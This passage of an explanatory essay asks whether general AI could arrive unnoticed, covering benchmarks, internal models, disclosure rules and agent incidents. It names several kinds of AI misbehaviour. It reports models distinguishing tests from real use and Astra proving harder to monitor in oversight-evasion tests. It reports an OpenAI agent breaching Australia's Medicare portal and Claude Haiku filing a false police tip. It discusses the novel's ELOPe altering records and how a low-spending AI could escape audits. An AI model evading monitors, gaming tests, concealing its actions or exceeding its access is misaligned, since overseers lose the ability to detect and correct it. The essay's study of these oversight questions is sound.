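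DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis thinks general AI hasn't arrived. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in October 2026 he expected it within two to three years, and that he had named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems. Nearly every human would fail one test he proposes, described in The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), which is to train an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

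Well-informed people therefore date the arrival of general AI anywhere from 2023 to 2029. They all knew about Astra, which was front-page news, but disagreed about what to call it. General AI could therefore arrive without most people agreeing on the day it happened. This is a milder failure than the one in Hertling's novel, where the staff don't know there is anything to argue about.

### When a test misses the ability

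Testing can also fail to reveal what a model can do. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two leading models released earlier in 2026 scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the unfamiliar games. Anyone relying on those scores would have thought this kind of learning was far away.

The software around the models was part of the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, also did badly at first, which puzzled OpenAI because Sol had already solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled when Sol could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

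This matters for ordinary software because product teams choose such settings. An email team might add a memory feature so that its assistant stops forgetting customers' names, and find that the assistant can now also run a project for a month. Nobody would have trained a new model, so nobody would have a clear reason to repeat the safety tests.

Good tests are also getting harder to make. METR reported in November 2026 that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. To calculate its time horizons, METR needs to know how long tasks take skilled people, and a single attempt at a 27-hour task takes a person more than three working days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. According to Axios, OpenAI acknowledged that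 Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in tests of whether it could evade oversight. OpenAI called the decline serious, though Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

### A general AI made of many agents

Nobody can give a patchwork AGI a single exam, because its general ability comes from many agents working together. Tomašev and colleagues warn that it "may lack a clear moment of arrival" and suggest three signs to watch for. Each would need different data, and each could produce false alarms:

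| Sign | Data needed | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| A group regularly solves tasks that none of its members can solve alone | Test results for the group and for each member | One agent has a database that the others lack |
| New collaborations produce new abilities at a growing rate | Dated records of which agents worked together and what they achieved | Many companies connect their agents in the same month |
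| Some agents form a stable cluster that exchanges a lot of information | Message records, and identities that can be traced when agents are copied or deleted | A payroll program talks to a bank all day |

Agents solving tasks together is the most direct sign, but also the most laborious to check. Fifty agents can form 230,300 groups of four. At one minute per group, testing them one after another would take 160 days, and by then the agents would have changed. In practice, a monitor would have to limit its tests to the groups that form on their own.

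The abilities must also cover enough kinds of thinking to count as general, so the dispute about definitions matters here too. Two agents that can do a company's accounts only by working together would be useful but unremarkable. Tomašev and colleagues accept that general ability might build up continuously, in which case they recommend watching how fast a group's abilities grow as well as whether they have crossed a threshold. They also suggest keeping some of the monitors' measures secret and changing them, because agents could learn to stay just below a fixed limit.

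The proposal assumes that agents trade with one another in a controlled market, where every agent has a verified owner and the operator keeps records that nobody can alter. On the open internet, hundreds of companies would hold the necessary data. Each could see its own agents' messages, but probably none could see the whole network. Companies also have good reasons not to share these records, which would reveal their customers and methods. Of the ways a general AI could go unnoticed, this seems the hardest to prevent, although there is little evidence so far that a patchwork of agents would become general before single models do.

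### Models that only the company has seen

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model that outsiders could not use. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service. OpenAI set no date for the model's release.

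ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) links that model to OpenAI's earlier announcement that an unnamed internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In September OpenAI also announced that an internal model had solved more than 100 open problems, but the company did not say which ones or when it would publish the solutions, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. So for several weeks a machine could solve problems that the world's best mathematicians had failed to solve, and almost everything outsiders knew about it came from short announcements.

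There were other cases that year. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research problems in February. About a month before Astra's release, an internal version solved a different set of open problems, which OpenAI presented in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Outsiders learned of one model through an accident, when OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in mentioned "an even more capable pre-release model" without naming it. Gizmodo asked OpenAI how that model was related to the one it was about to launch, and got no reply.

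A delay of a few months matters more as progress speeds up. If a company's internal models follow METR's trend, in which time horizons double every 3.6 months, then a company that keeps its models private for six months can do tasks

2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.2

times as long as those the public has seen. That is a substantial lead, but it is a lead on a familiar path. Someone who had followed OpenAI's public models would have been surprised by how good the mathematics was, but not by the kind of company or program that produced it.

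### What developers have to disclose

Most of the rules apply when a company releases a model, so they have little force while it keeps the model to itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that an American executive order of June 2026 lets developers give government agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. The article also reports that the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models on August 2, 2026, but can use it only once a model is on the market.

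California goes further. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. But the public can't demand to see these reports, and because the law is about catastrophes, a company wouldn't have to report a general AI that seemed harmless.

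Companies' own policies have a similar gap. OpenAI's safety framework sets thresholds for particular dangers, and Astra was the first model the company rated "critical" in computer security, meaning it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step help. OpenAI slowed the release to do more testing and made the rating public. People were therefore warned about a dangerous skill, but under the same policy they would not have been warned about a model that was merely good at everything an office manager does, which is closer to what ELOPe becomes.

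Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, the arrival of general AI once had legal consequences. According to Siegler, Brockman told reporters that the term no longer triggers anything in the contract. Siegler thinks it has become a marketing term. While the trigger existed, two companies with opposing interests had a reason to argue about the evidence. Now OpenAI can decide when to announce general AI, or whether to announce it at all, based on what suits the company.

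### Months before anyone was told

AI agents have already taken real-world actions that only became known months later. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

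In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police complained it took two months for anyone to detect and report what had happened. The evidence was there all along, but the tip had been marked as spam.

Neither agent was a general AI hiding from its makers, and both companies eventually disclosed what had happened. But these are two of the best-resourced AI developers, and they keep detailed records of what their models do. An ordinary company that connects a downloaded model to its email would probably take longer to find out, and David's quarrel over servers in the novel lasts only two weeks.

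### Could anyone hide it?

A reasonable reply to all this is that a general AI would be too useful and too expensive to stay hidden. A great many people use AI every day and try it on everything they can think of. Companies and outside groups test each new model within hours. Training a leading model takes so many chips that hundreds of people must know about it; Astra's training used more than 100,000 chips at one site in Texas. AI companies also tend to boast about their work. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (December 2026) reported Altman's prediction that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe.

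Heavy use is probably the best protection against a general AI going unnoticed. OpenAI realised that something was wrong with Sol's test results because people had already seen what Sol could do elsewhere. Mathematicians working with Meta's Muse Spark solved five open problems through an ordinary chat window, so users can find out what a public model is capable of without special access. A widely used model is therefore unlikely to be general for long without somebody noticing how capable it is. There is much less protection when only a few employees use a model, or when an agent works in the background and never talks to customers.

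Server bills are a weaker safeguard than they seem. They would reveal somebody training a leading model, but running one is far cheaper. A copy of Kimi K3 would need only about eight modern AI servers, whereas ELOPe gains 5,000. A bill also shows how much computing a program used, not what the program achieved with it. OpenAI says finding its ten results in mathematics and computer science took about $2,000 worth of tokens at Sol's prices, which would look the same in a company's accounts as $2,000 spent on summarising meetings.

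In the novel, the engineers rely on computer systems that ELOPe can alter, so the auditor, Gene Keyes, gets further than they do with his paper accounts. He can tell that something is wrong without defining general AI, or even suspecting that one exists, because he sees that money has gone somewhere nobody can explain.

Any record the program can't change would work as well as paper, such as a bank statement, an electricity meter or a supplier's copy of an invoice. Tomašev and colleagues want tamper-proof records of what agents do for much the same reason. But Keyes succeeds partly because ELOPe spends so much money, taking thousands of servers, hiring contractors and buying weapons. A program that pursued its goal with a few dozen chips and some well-timed emails would leave no discrepancies in his ledgers.
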